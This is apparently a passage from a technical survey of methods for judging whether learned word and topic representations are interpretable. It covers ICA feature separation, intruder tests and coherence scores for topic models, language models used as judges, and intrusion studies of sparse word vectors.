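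Honkela and colleagues published the lists for all ten features, so readers can also see the messy ones. They concede that features 1 and 2 combine several things, and blame this on having only ten features. They were slightly disappointed that modal verbs shared no feature with other verbs. Feature 8 collects adjectives but also includes *network* and *control*, which they explain by pointing to phrases where a noun takes the place of an adjective. Each explanation is plausible but came after the results, as did some of Elman's labels for his clusters.

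The choice of words also made a good result more likely than a random hundred words would have. Honkela and colleagues took the most frequent nouns, verbs, articles, conjunctions and pronouns, then added words such as *did* to make some classes more complete. They left out particles and similar words because many of these are used in ways that no other word is.

### Ten thousand words

For a second experiment, Honkela and colleagues used about 22 million words of books from Project Gutenberg. They analysed the 10,000 most frequent words that also appear in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English with a grammatical label on every word. The context was now the word before as well as the word after, and they describe the analysis as having 100 features. This gave a million values, compared with a thousand in the e-mail study, which they considered impossible to analyse by hand.

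Scale is a stronger argument against reading by hand when models are being compared, since someone could still have read a hundred lists of top words in an afternoon. Honkela and colleagues wanted to compare ICA with SVD at sizes from 20 to 80 features, running ICA five times at each size. If the sizes go up in tens, that makes 1,750 ICA features. A reader who got through them all would still need a way to turn 1,750 impressions into a verdict, and would have to apply the same standard throughout.

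They therefore used the word-class labels of the Brown corpus in place of a reader's judgment. They recorded every label each word has in the corpus and dropped the classes with no words in the vocabulary, which left 58. To measure how well the features matched the classes, they used a separation measure from Väyrynen and Honkela's *Comparison of Independent Component Analysis and Singular Value Decomposition* (2005).

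The measure takes two classes, say adjectives and verbs, and two features. It treats each word's values on the two features as coordinates (*x*, *y*) and scores the word as follows:

- an adjective that is not a verb scores |*x*| − |*y*|;
- a verb that is not an adjective scores |*y*| − |*x*|;
- a word in both classes scores its distance from the origin, √(*x*² + *y*²);
- a word in neither class scores minus that distance.

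The separation for this choice of classes and features is the average over all the words. A high value means that adjectives lie along the first axis and verbs along the second, while other words stay near zero. The measure ignores plus and minus signs because ICA does not determine them, so reversing all the values of a feature gives an equally good solution.

An example with four invented words shows how much this depends on the axes. A 45-degree rotation replaces each word's coordinates (*x*, *y*) with ((*x* − *y*)/√2, (*x* + *y*)/√2).

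| Word's class | Original position | Score | After rotation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective only | (2.0, 0.1) | 1.90 | (1.34, 1.48) | −0.14 |
| Verb only | (0.2, 1.8) | 1.60 | (−1.13, 1.41) | 0.28 |
| Both | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.41 | (0.00, 1.41) | 1.41 |
| Neither | (0.1, 0.2) | −0.22 | (−0.07, 0.21) | −0.22 |
| Average | | 1.17 | | 0.33 |

The separation falls from about 1.17 to about 0.33. The whole drop comes from the two words that belong to a single class, because rotating the axes doesn't change a word's distance from the origin.

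For each pair of classes, Honkela and colleagues tried every pair of features and kept the highest separation. They then averaged these values over all 1,711 pairs of classes, including each class paired with itself. ICA scored higher than SVD from 20 to 80 features, and both scores rose with the number of features. With 60 features, the best ICA pair for adjectives and verbs lined up with the axes more clearly than the best SVD pair.

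The scale of their plot runs from −1.7 to −1.1. The scores are negative because, with 58 classes, most words belong to neither of the two being compared, and the formula subtracts each such word's distance from the origin. Adding 20 of these words at a distance of 1 to the invented example would lower its average from 1.17 to −0.64, although the adjective and the verb would be as well separated as before. The scores are therefore meaningful only in comparison with each other, and there is no threshold above which a set of features counts as readable.

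Honkela and colleagues ran ICA five times because it starts from a random point and may not find the same features each time. They plotted the average score with its standard deviation, which shows how repeatable the score is but not whether the runs found the same features.

### What the separation measure misses

The measure improved on reading lists of words because it uses classes that linguists had fixed in advance, applies to every word, and compares two methods on the same data. It is also sensitive to rotation of the features. Honkela and colleagues point out that ICA and SVD should separate the classes about equally well if all the features are available at once, because the two sets of features contain the same information.

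An alternative explanation of ICA's lead is that its features are sparse, with most words close to zero. Honkela and colleagues scaled every feature to a variance of one, but features with equal variance can differ greatly in how far the average word is from zero. If a feature's values follow a bell curve, the average distance is 0.80. If the feature is 10 or −10 for one word in a hundred and zero for the rest, the average distance is 0.1. Most words belong to neither class and lower the score the further they are from zero, so sparse features would score well even if their few strong words had nothing to do with grammar. Shuffling the Brown labels among the words and recomputing both curves would show how much of ICA's lead is due to sparsity alone. The plots of adjectives and verbs suggest that sparsity doesn't explain the whole lead.

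A feature can also be readable and add nothing to the score, because the measure is based only on classes that somebody has listed. For example, a reader understands the sciences feature of the e-mail study at once, but the Brown labels are mostly grammatical, and *psychology* has the same label as many other singular nouns.

The measure is also generous because it keeps only the best pair of features. Adding 50 columns of random numbers to a good set of features would make most of the features unreadable, but the score couldn't fall because the old best pairs would still be available. The SVD curve can't fall either, because a larger SVD contains all the components of a smaller one. The result therefore compares whole sets of features and doesn't measure what share of them a person could read.

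The test is easy even for words that belong to both classes. A word such as *open*, which can be an adjective or a verb, scores 1.41 at (1.0, 1.0) and also at (1.41, 0), where the verb feature is absent. Reducing corpus labels to yes or no adds to the problem, because a word that the corpus labels once as a verb and a hundred times as an adjective counts fully as both.

Lindh-Knuutila and Honkela (2015), in *Exploratory analysis of semantic categories*, later tried a measure closer to what a reader does. They took the ten strongest words on each component and checked whether at least nine (the strict test) or at least six (the looser test) belonged to the same one of 53 categories, such as sports or metals. With 50 ICA components, an average of 17 categories passed the strict test and about 37 passed the looser one. They also assigned the words to categories at random, a control that the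 separation measure lacked, and found no matches.

Lindh-Knuutila and Honkela's strict score fell from 17.1 with 80 components to 14.9 with 100. They suggest that the extra components split categories into smaller groups. Those groups might be just as easy to read, or easier, but they would not match a fixed list of categories. Lindh-Knuutila and Honkela therefore do not treat either the human categories or the automatic ones as the standard for the other.

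Grammar probably suits matching well, because linguists have long had lists of word classes. People agree much less about names for subjects. Deerwester and colleagues cite a finding that two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20 percent of the time. Nobody in the Gutenberg experiment read the features to check whether those with higher separation were easier to name.

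## Intruder tests and coherence scores for topic models (since 2009)

Honkela and colleagues had used a list of word classes instead of readers' judgments. In 2009, researchers working on topic models used readers again, but gave them a task with a right answer.

A topic model represents each topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary and each document as a mixture of topics. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) shows some topics from a model of *New York Times* articles. The most probable words of one topic include *computer*, *technology* and *internet*, and those of another include *play*, *film* and *movie*. An article about downloading films can draw on both topics, so the mixture is a distributed representation of the article.

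To predict how likely a word *w* is in a document *d*, the model adds up the contributions of all its topics:

*p*(*w* | *d*) = Σ *p*(*w* | *z*) *p*(*z* | *d*), summed over the topics *z*.

Before 2009, researchers mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words in documents kept out of its training. Many papers also printed a few topics that looked good, or simply asserted that the topics were meaningful.

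Held-out likelihood depends only on the sum in the formula, and different topics can produce the same sum. Suppose we replace a model's clean cooking topic *C* and clean law topic *L* with the blends 0.7*C* + 0.3*L* and 0.3*C* + 0.7*L*. A document that was 60 percent cooking and 40 percent law becomes 75 percent the first blend and 25 percent the second, and every word in it has the same probability as before. A reader would much prefer the clean topics, but the blends can give the same probabilities for any document with between 30 and 70 percent of each topic.

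### Finding the intruder

Chang and colleagues devised the word intrusion test to measure whether a topic's words belong together. For each question, they took the topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, chosen at random from words with a low probability in that topic and a high probability in another. They shuffled the six words and asked a judge to pick the one that didn't belong.

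Most people quickly find the intruder in *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*. In *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, no word stands out, so people tend to guess. The intruder has a low probability in the tested topic, which makes it less likely to belong there, and a high probability in another topic, so that judges don't reject it just for being rare. Chang and colleagues also told the judges to go by meaning and to ignore spelling and grammar.

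They call the score for a topic its model precision:

model precision = judges who picked the intruder / all judges.

A judge who guesses at random among six words is right one time in six, so the chance level is about 0.17. Chang and colleagues used eight judges per question, which makes a single topic's score rather coarse. If all eight guess, the probability that at least two are right is 40 percent, so a score of 0.25 is weak evidence that a topic is coherent. The probability that at least four are right is only about 3 percent.

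A score can also fall below the chance level. One topic had the top words *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*. Seven of the eight judges picked *taxis* as the intruder, so the precision was at most 0.125, even though the other four words obviously go together. A low score can therefore mean that a topic has no theme, or that it has a clear theme and one bad word.

The intruder test requires only a ranked list and an item from outside that list. Researchers have since adapted the test to the axes of word vectors and the features of sparse autoencoders.

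### Finding the intruding topic

A model can have sensible topics and still assign them to the wrong documents. To test for this, Chang and colleagues showed judges the title and first few sentences of a document along with four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three were the document's most probable topics. The fourth was a random topic with a low probability in that document, and the judge had to find it. A judge who guessed would be right one time in four.

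Here they scored errors by how badly the judge and the model disagreed. If θ is the share of the document that the model gives to a topic, the topic log odds is the average over judges of

log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic the judge picked).

A judge who finds the intruder contributes zero, which is also the highest possible score for a document. Mistaking the document's main topic for the intruder lowers the score more than mistaking a minor one. Suppose the intruder has a share of 0.01, six judges find it, one picks a topic with a share of 0.05, and one picks a topic with a share of 0.30. The two errors contribute −1.61 and −3.40, so the average over the eight judges is −0.63.

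The *Wikipedia* article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well because it was easy for both people and the model to assign to topics. The article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored badly because the judges' choices of fitting topics differed from the model's.

This score depends on the model's topic shares as well as the judges' answers. If the intruder's share in the example were 0.0001, the same answers would give −1.78. A model that gives unlikely topics extremely small shares can therefore score worse than one that gives them larger shares, even if people make just as many mistakes on both. Counting correct answers avoids this problem. In *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017), Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin reran topic intrusion on 100 documents from each of two collections with five topic models. They reported both the log odds and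 the share of judges who found the intruding topic.

### Better predictions, worse topics

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of model. The oldest, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), learns each document's topic shares separately. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the shares as random draws from a common distribution, in which topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) also learns which topics tend to occur together. They trained each kind with 50, 100 and 150 topics on each of two collections, 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 *Wikipedia* articles. They left out proper nouns because early trials had required too much general knowledge.

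The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A job of ten questions paid between 7 and 15 cents. At those rates, eight judgments on each of a model's 50 topics cost between $2.80 and $6.

CTM generally predicted held-out text best, but people found its topics the least meaningful. On *Wikipedia* with 150 topics, its average log likelihood per word was −7.387, against LDA's −7.427. If these are natural logarithms, CTM gave about 4 percent more probability per word. In most cases, though, LDA had the highest model precision. When Chang and colleagues plotted precision against likelihood for each kind of model, the trend lines sloped downwards, so the versions that predicted better tended to have topics that people understood less well.

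The conflict is real, but the results are somewhat less consistent than this summary suggests. CTM had the best likelihood in only three of the six comparisons, though it came first in five on a related measure, how highly the model ranked the words that actually occurred. Each trend line is based on only three model sizes. Chang and colleagues also point out that the test may be biased against CTM. Because CTM learns which topics go together, the intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one being tested, which makes the question harder. The same could happen in any model with 150 topics, since some of them are bound to be closely related.

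Despite these doubts, the experiment meant that researchers could no longer treat a higher likelihood as evidence of more meaningful topics. They had been using likelihood to improve topic models while presenting the topics to users as themes. The experiment also gave them a test that could show a topic to be bad. Chang and colleagues recommended evaluations based on real tasks. They also suggested developing a computational substitute for the human judges, which many researchers went on to pursue.

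### Scoring topics by counting words

A program can estimate whether words belong together by checking how often they occur near each other in a large body of text. Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, did this with pointwise mutual information (PMI). For two words *a* and *b*,

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is based on the ratio of the probability of finding two words in the same short stretch of text to what that probability would be if the words were independent. Newman and colleagues estimated PMI by sliding a ten-word window over more than two million Wikipedia articles. A topic's ten top words form 45 pairs, and the topic's score is the mean or median PMI of those pairs.

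They compared this and 14 other automatic scores with human ratings of topics learned from 55,000 news articles in one experiment and 12,000 books in another. People found *space, earth, moon, science, scientist* coherent, but not *king, bond, berry, bill, ray*. On the news topics, median PMI had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, almost the same as the 0.79 agreement among the human raters. Scores based on WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of relations between words, reached at most 0.38. A score that searched Google for all ten words and counted how often they appeared in the titles of the top hundred results did slightly better than PMI, at 0.80. However, its results were less consistent, and nobody can repeat it exactly once the search engine changes.

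Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, proposed a score that needs no outside text, because it counts how often words share a document in the collection being modelled. It uses conditional probability in place of PMI. If *a* ranks above *b* in the topic, the pair contributes

log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / *p*(*a*)],

which is the log probability of finding *b* where *a* occurs.

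Common words can distort this score. Suppose two words occur in 1% and 2% of documents, and together in 0.1%. That is five times as often as if they were independent, and if the rarer word ranks higher, the pair contributes log 0.1, or −2.30. An unrelated pair whose lower-ranked word occurs in a fifth of all documents contributes log 0.2, or −1.61, so it scores higher than the related pair.

PMI has the opposite bias, towards rare words. Two words that only ever occur together get a PMI of 6.9 if each has a probability of 0.001, but only 4.6 if each has a probability of 0.01. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, corrected for this by using normalised PMI (NPMI), which divides PMI by −log *p*(*a*, *b*). For the words with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the calculation is

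NPMI = log(0.001 / (0.01 × 0.02)) / (−log 0.001) = log 5 / log 1000 = 1.61 / 6.91 ≈ 0.23.

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) ranges from −1 to 1. Independent words score 0, and words that only occur together score 1, however rare they are. Lau and colleagues compared NPMI with PMI on two topics that people had given full marks, *cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor* and *album, band, music, release, song*. On a scale from 0 to 1, PMI scored them 0.61 and 0.37, apparently because *album* is about eleven times as common as *cell*. NPMI scored them 0.59 and 0.56.

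### Agreement with the judges

Lau and colleagues tested these scores on the topics from the 2009 experiment and also automated the intruder test. Their program learned to rank the six words in a question by how weakly each was associated with the others, using PMI and conditional probabilities in both directions. Because a computer plants the intruders, it can produce training questions with known answers without hand labeling.

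They compared the automated intruder test with the human one, and the coherence scores with new ratings from an average of 8.4 people per topic. The table shows the correlations when the word counts come from the same kind of text as the topics. Each cell lists the result for *Wikipedia* first and the *New York Times* second.

| Automatic score | Human measure | Per model | Per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
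| Intruder test with PMI | Intruder test | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.55, 0.60 |
| PMI | Rating | 0.49, 0.97 | 0.53, 0.72 |
| Log conditional probability | Rating | 0.96, 0.89 | 0.58, 0.47 |
| NPMI | Rating | 0.90, 0.98 | 0.64, 0.74 |

The per-model correlations were calculated from scores averaged over all of a model's topics, so errors on individual topics largely cancelled out. These correlations are high, but each is based on only nine models. With nine independent points, an observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.59 to 0.98, and these nine models are not fully independent because they are three methods at three sizes.

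The per-topic correlations use about 900 topics and are much lower. A correlation of 0.64 means NPMI accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in people's ratings. A typical rater's correlation with the average of the other raters was slightly lower, at 0.62. On the intruder test, two random groups of judges agreed with each other at around 0.75, compared with about 0.6 for the program. So the scores seemed good enough for comparing models like these nine, but not for deciding whether a particular topic makes sense.

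The two human measures had a correlation of at least 0.90 per model but only about 0.65 per topic. Lau and colleagues looked at the largest disagreements and found several causes. Raters didn't mind *loch* in a list with *business*, *company*, *corporation* and *shareholder*, but three quarters of the judges in the intruder test missed the real intruder because *loch* looked so out of place. Sometimes the random intruder happened to fit, as when *singer* was added to *composer*, *jazz*, *music*, *opera* and *piano*. An intruder can also be odd enough to find easily even when the other words don't form a theme. All the judges found the intruder in *choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist*, a list that raters thought had almost nothing in common.

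### The challenge from Hoyle and colleagues

By 2021, researchers usually relied on NPMI to claim that a new topic model was better. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined forty papers on neural topic models. All forty claimed to produce more coherent topics, but none included a systematic human evaluation. Only ten clearly identified the text used for counting words, which is needed to reproduce a coherence score.

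Lau and colleagues had validated the coherence scores on older models, but Hoyle and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to doubt that the result holds for neural topic models. These models often use word vectors, and some common ways of learning word vectors amount to compressing a table of PMI values. A model that uses such vectors could therefore produce topics with high NPMI scores without describing the documents well.

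They tested this with LDA and two neural models, the Dirichlet variational autoencoder (D-VAE) and the embedded topic model. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the version with the highest NPMI, as a developer would. This gave 50 topics per model on *Wikipedia* and another 50 on the *New York Times*. They had at least fifteen paid workers judge each topic in each task, having calculated that the eight judges used in earlier studies were too few to detect realistic differences between models. In one task, workers rated a topic's top ten words on a three-point scale. In the other, they looked for an intruder word mixed in with five of the top ten.

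D-VAE's *Wikipedia* topics had a much higher average NPMI than LDA's (0.256 against 0.156, scored on each topic's top five words). The human results differed only slightly, with D-VAE ahead on the intruder test and LDA ahead on the ratings. Across individual topics, no version of NPMI or C_V had a rank correlation above 0.48 with either human measure. C_V is a popular score that represents each top word by its NPMI with all the top words and measures how similar these representations are.

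Hoyle and colleagues then estimated how often a coherence score would mislead a developer. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and tested whether the sets differed significantly by the automatic score and by the human judgments. Depending on the task and the text, between 31 and 48 percent of the significant differences found with NPMI were not significant by the human judgments. The lowest rate for any score was 19 percent, with C_V.

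These correlations may be somewhat too low, because every model in the study had been selected for high NPMI, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken correlations. But developers select their models in the same way, so the study reflects how they use the scores.

One reason for the disagreement is that coherence scores favour obscure topics. D-VAE found one in the *Times* that begins *inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr*. These abbreviations constantly occur together in financial reports, so the topic has a very high NPMI of 0.56, but workers rated it 1.6 out of 3. The topic *city, mayor, state, new_york* scored only 0.09, although every worker found the intruder. Workers said they knew most of the words over 90 percent of the time for LDA but only 70 percent for D-VAE. Excluding answers from workers who didn't know the words raised D-VAE's human scores, but the automatic scores still exaggerated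 the differences between models.

Judges may sometimes miss the intruder in a coherent topic because they don't know the documents. Only 23 percent found it in an LDA topic with *bedroom*, *bath*, *taxes*, *market* and *broker*, words that seem unrelated to someone who doesn't know that the *Times* prints property listings. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that both kinds of evaluation need rethinking, because users of topic models, unlike crowdworkers, usually know their documents well.

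In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of topic model on 16,917 philosophy of science articles and recruited philosophy students with training in the subject as judges. Five of the students did the intruder test. Each question had four top words and one intruder, so the chance level was 0.2. Top2Vec and BERTopic both find topics by clustering document vectors, but Top2Vec had the highest C_V at every size and the lowest intruder score, 0.69, while BERTopic had the second-lowest C_V and the highest intruder score, 0.90.

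Given the students' training, unfamiliarity with the words is less likely to explain the whole conflict. Unfamiliarity may still play a part, since Top2Vec picks the words closest to the centre of a cluster whether or not they are common. The confidence intervals are wide, and the study covers a single subject.

Prouteau and colleagues also checked the old worry that some models get harder intruders than others. They used vectors from a language model to measure how similar each intruder was to the topic's words. More similar intruders were harder to find, but the effect was weak, with a correlation of −0.145 between similarity and accuracy. Correcting for it lowered BERTopic's score by 1.35 percentage points, and Top2Vec remained last.

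Coherence scores and word intrusion don't measure whether a model's topics differ from one another. A model that learned the same excellent topic fifty times could get a nearly perfect score. Researchers therefore often report diversity, the number of different words in all the top-word lists divided by the total length of the lists. Prouteau and colleagues added a human version called topic word mixing. They showed five other students eight words, either the top eight of one topic or the top four from each of two similar topics, and asked whether they saw one topic or two. Top2Vec, which had almost perfect diversity, also did best on this test. However, the students agreed with one another much less than on the intruder test. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for mixing and 0.69 for intrusion.

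### Language models as judges

A language model might be a better substitute for a human reader than word counts are. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar, Hoyle and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the same two tasks, using the 300 topics from the 2021 study.

On the rating task, ChatGPT's answers correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings over both collections, compared with 0.44 for NPMI. Agreement among the people was 0.65, which left little room for improvement. Stammbach and colleagues also gave NPMI an advantage by using its best result from several settings.

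In the intruder test, ChatGPT found 72.2 percent of the intruders and people found 71.2 percent, but they often succeeded on different topics. The correlation between their per-topic results was only 0.36, lower than the 0.40 that NPMI reached at its best setting. Matching the human average therefore doesn't show that a program can replace human judges, because the program may still disagree with them about which topics are readable.

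Stammbach and colleagues also tried to use ChatGPT to choose the number of topics. They trained 20 versions of LDA, with between 20 and 400 topics, on summaries of bills that people had sorted into 21 subjects. ChatGPT's ratings of the top words favoured 100 topics, but they did not track how well the models reproduced the human categories. The researchers also had ChatGPT label each of a topic's ten most typical documents, then checked how often the labels agreed. This agreement did track how well the models reproduced the human categories, and both measures favoured 20 topics. They had used the same bill summaries to find a good prompt, but the method also worked on *Wikipedia* articles. A topic's top words can be easy to read but describe its documents poorly, which is the problem that topic intrusion was meant to detect.

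More recent proposals also take the documents into account. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) argues that evaluations should test what a topic model can do in practice and rely less on traditional metrics detached from its intended use. In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) have a language model read a document and suggest keywords, then compare these with the words the topic model assigns to the same document. A topic model can do well only if its topics contain suitable words and it matches them to the right documents, so this comparison tests both at once.

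This method treats the language model's keywords as the correct answer, so its validity depends on whether people would choose similar ones. Yang and colleagues checked this on news articles that already had keywords supplied by people. They scored topic models against the language model's keywords and against people's, and the correlation between the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.68. Even at 0.68, scores based on the language model's keywords account for less than half of the variation in scores based on people's.

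## Intruder tests and their automatic substitutes for word vectors (2012 to 2024)

A word's nearest neighbours are often easy to understand even when the axes of its vector are not. *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) gives an example from word vectors made by SVD. The words closest to *pear* are *mango*, *plum*, *cranberry*, *blueberry* and *melon*. But on the axis where *pear* has its largest value, the top words are *action*, *records*, *government*, *record* and *search*.

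Several groups tried to build word vectors with dimensions that people could interpret, and tested the results with the intruder test, borrowed from topic modeling. Others replaced the human judges with formulas, and later with language models.

### Choosing an intruder for an axis

Murphy and colleagues' method, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), describes each word as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. If *x*ᵢ is the data for word *i*, the rows of *D* are the patterns and *a*ᵢ lists how much of each pattern the word receives, the method minimises

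Σᵢ (‖*x*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ*D*‖² + λ‖*a*ᵢ‖₁), with every entry of *a*ᵢ zero or more.

The first term is the error of the description. The second is the sum of the word's weights multiplied by a constant λ, so a weight that barely reduces the error shrinks to exactly zero. The method also limits the length of each pattern, because otherwise making the patterns longer and the weights smaller would lower the penalty without changing the error. With 1,000 axes, a word had nonzero weights on about 51 of them.

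Murphy and colleagues took the idea partly from psychology. When people are asked to describe a thing, they list perhaps 10 to 20 properties it has and don't mention the ones it lacks, such as wheels on a dog.

To test an axis, they sorted the words by their values on it and took the top five. The intruder was a word from the bottom half of the list that was also in the top 10 percent on some other axis. As in the topic-model test, a word chosen this way is unlikely to fit the theme but isn't odd in itself. A judge who guesses has a one in six chance of being right.

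One of their questions was *bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet*. The intruder is *quickly*, and the other words name parts of a house. But *quickly* is also the only adverb, so it would be just as easy to find among five unrelated nouns. The rule for choosing intruders does not require them to be the same part of speech as the top words, so some correct answers may show only that an axis favours nouns.

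The test also covers only one end of each axis. This doesn't matter for NNSE, whose axes have no negative values, but an SVD axis has two ends, and which one is called positive is arbitrary. An SVD axis with a clear theme at its negative end could fail the test.

### Four studies with different tests

Murphy and colleagues paid three workers on Mechanical Turk a cent each per question and took the majority answer. They tested every axis of the models with 50 and 300 axes, and 300 random axes of the models with 1,000. At sizes of 50, 300 and 1,000, the judges found the intruder on 72, 92 and 86 percent of the NNSE axes, compared with 44, 46 and 28 percent for SVD. In tests of word similarity and classification, NNSE needed about 1,000 axes to do as well as SVD did with 200 or 300, so the fairest comparison is between NNSE with 1,000 axes (86 percent) and SVD with 300 (46 percent).

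In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used a similar penalty to convert existing word vectors into longer ones with more than 90 percent zeros. They converted four sets of vectors, including sets from GloVe and skip-gram, two widely used methods that learn from which words occur near each other. From each set they tested the 25 axes on which the words' values varied most. Three judges were right 57 percent of the time on average for the original vectors and 71 percent for the sparse ones. Agreement among the judges rose from 70 to 77 percent, and Fleiss' kappa from 0.40 to 0.45.

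*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) converted GloVe and word2vec vectors with a sparse autoencoder of 1,000 hidden units, each with an activity *z* between 0 and 1. One part of the training penalty keeps a unit's average activity low, but an average of 0.5 over four words could mean 0.5 for every word, which is not sparse. The penalty therefore also includes *z*(1 − *z*), which adds 0.25 for each of those four values but would add nothing if two were one and two were zero.

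Three workers judged 300 axes for each of six sets of vectors, giving 5,400 answers. For vectors based on GloVe, a majority of the workers found 23 percent of the intruders with the original axes, 28 percent with Faruqui and colleagues' method and 68 percent with SPINE. For vectors based on word2vec, the figures were 26, 42 and 75 percent.

In *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?* (2022), Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues compared SPINE with their own method, SINr, on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. SINr links words that occur together, divides the resulting network into clusters and describes each word by its links to the clusters. The judges were 19 master's students in language processing. Because so many SINr values are zero, the researchers showed only three top words per axis and took the intruder from the bottom 30 percent. The students confidently found 36 percent of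 the intruders for SPINE, and 31 and 35 percent for two versions of SINr.

| Study | Top words shown | Axes tested | Judges per question | Intruders found, sparse vectors | Agreement, sparse vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 5 | 300 random, of 1,000 | 3, majority | 86% | not reported |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 4 | 25 most variable, from each of 4 sets | 3, averaged | 71% | 77%, kappa 0.45 |
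| Subramanian and colleagues | 4 | 300 random, of 1,000 | 3, majority | 68%, 75% | all three agree on 47%, 48% |
| Prouteau and colleagues | 3 | 200 per model | 3 or 4, could hesitate | 31% to 36% | kappa 0.23 overall |

These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because Faruqui and colleagues' method scored 71 percent in their own paper but only 28 and 42 percent in the SPINE study. Scores for the original vectors also fell, from 57 percent to 23 and 26, so something other than the method must account for much of the drop. The choice of axes is a likely cause, since Faruqui and colleagues tested the most variable axes (at most 25 out of 3,000 for the longest vectors), which may be much easier to interpret than random ones.

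The SPINE study also put Faruqui and colleagues' method at some disadvantage, because Subramanian and colleagues cut its vectors to 1,000 axes to match their own. They had chosen SPINE's settings using Lau and colleagues' automatic coherence score, while Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method on word similarity. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain a gap of 68 to 28.

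Scoring by majority vote also changes the reported accuracy. Suppose each of three judges is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the four other words. Averaging their individual scores would give 70 percent, but at least two of them find the intruder 78 percent of the time. When all three judges disagreed, Subramanian and colleagues picked one of their answers at random, which raises the figure to 83 percent.

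The French students could mark a word as probably the intruder or indicate that they were hesitating between two. SPINE's score rises from 36 to 56 percent if cases where the real intruder was one of the two count as correct. If those students had been forced to guess, about half of the extra 20 points would have been correct answers, giving a score of around 46 percent. That is still far below the 75 percent in the original SPINE study. Prouteau and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vocabulary, since the original study used only about 15,000 frequent words. The language, judges and training text also differed, so their experiment can't separate these causes.

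High agreement among judges does not by itself show that an axis is readable. For the original GloVe axes, at least two of the three SPINE judges chose the same word on 76 percent of the questions. They agreed on the intruder on only 23 percent of the questions, and on a wrong word on more than half. Random guessing would make at least two judges agree 52 percent of the time.

### The distance ratio

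Sun and colleagues (2016) replaced the judge with a calculation, the distance ratio. For each axis it takes a set *T* of top words and an intruder *b*, chosen much as in the human test, and computes

distance ratio = [average of dist(*w*, *b*) for *w* in *T*] / [average of dist(*w*, *w*′) for pairs in *T*].

The distances are between the complete word vectors. The score for a set of vectors is the average ratio over its axes. The ratio is high when the top words of an axis are similar to each other and the intruder is different from them.

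Suppose an axis has the top words *bus*, *car* and *train*, whose pairwise distances are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the intruder *piano* is 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5 away from them. The average distance is 1.2 between the top words and 2.4 from them to the intruder, so the ratio is 2. The ratio would be 1 if the top words were, on average, as far from each other as from the intruder.

A rotation preserves all distances but changes which words rank highest on each axis, so the ratio can still distinguish good axes from bad ones. But Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, object that such scores are computed directly from the vectors being judged and need not reflect how people interpret them. If a training error places unrelated words close together, an axis that ranks those words highest will get a high ratio.

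Sparsity alone can also push the ratio above 1. Suppose each word has the value 1 on two randomly chosen axes and 0 on hundreds of others. Two top words of an axis share that axis but usually not their second one, so they differ in two coordinates and are √2 apart. The intruder usually differs from each of them in four coordinates, a distance of 2. The ratio is about 1.41, although the axes mean nothing. A researcher comparing sparse with dense vectors would need a control with the same sparsity and shuffled values to know how much of the sparse vectors' higher ratio came from meaningful axes.

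Şenel and colleagues also describe a related score by Zobnin, based on how tightly words cluster along an axis. Zobnin showed that no rotation changes the score's total over all axes, so a gain on one axis is always offset by losses on others. The average therefore can't be used to tell whether a rotation has helped, even if people find the new axes much easier to read.

### Matching axes with 110 categories

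Şenel and colleagues wanted a score that didn't need new judges for every axis but still depended on human judgments. They argued that people interpret an axis by looking for a group that its most extreme words belong to. If a dataset contained all the groups people might think of, a program could check whether the extreme words belonged to one of them.

Their dataset, SEMCAT, contains 6,559 words in 110 categories, such as *car*, *cooking* and *geography*, with an average of 91 words each. They adapted it from word lists that a website had published for teaching. For axis *i* and category *j*, the score at the positive end is

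IS⁺ᵢⱼ = 100 × |*S*ⱼ ∩ *V*⁺ᵢ(λ*n*ⱼ)| / *n*ⱼ.

*S*ⱼ is the set of words in the category, *n*ⱼ is their number, and *V*⁺ᵢ(λ*n*ⱼ) is the set of the top λ*n*ⱼ words on the axis. λ sets how far down the axis to look and is unrelated to the penalty in NNSE. Şenel and colleagues recommend a value of 5. They calculate the same score for the negative end, keep each axis's highest score over both ends and all categories, and then average over the axes.

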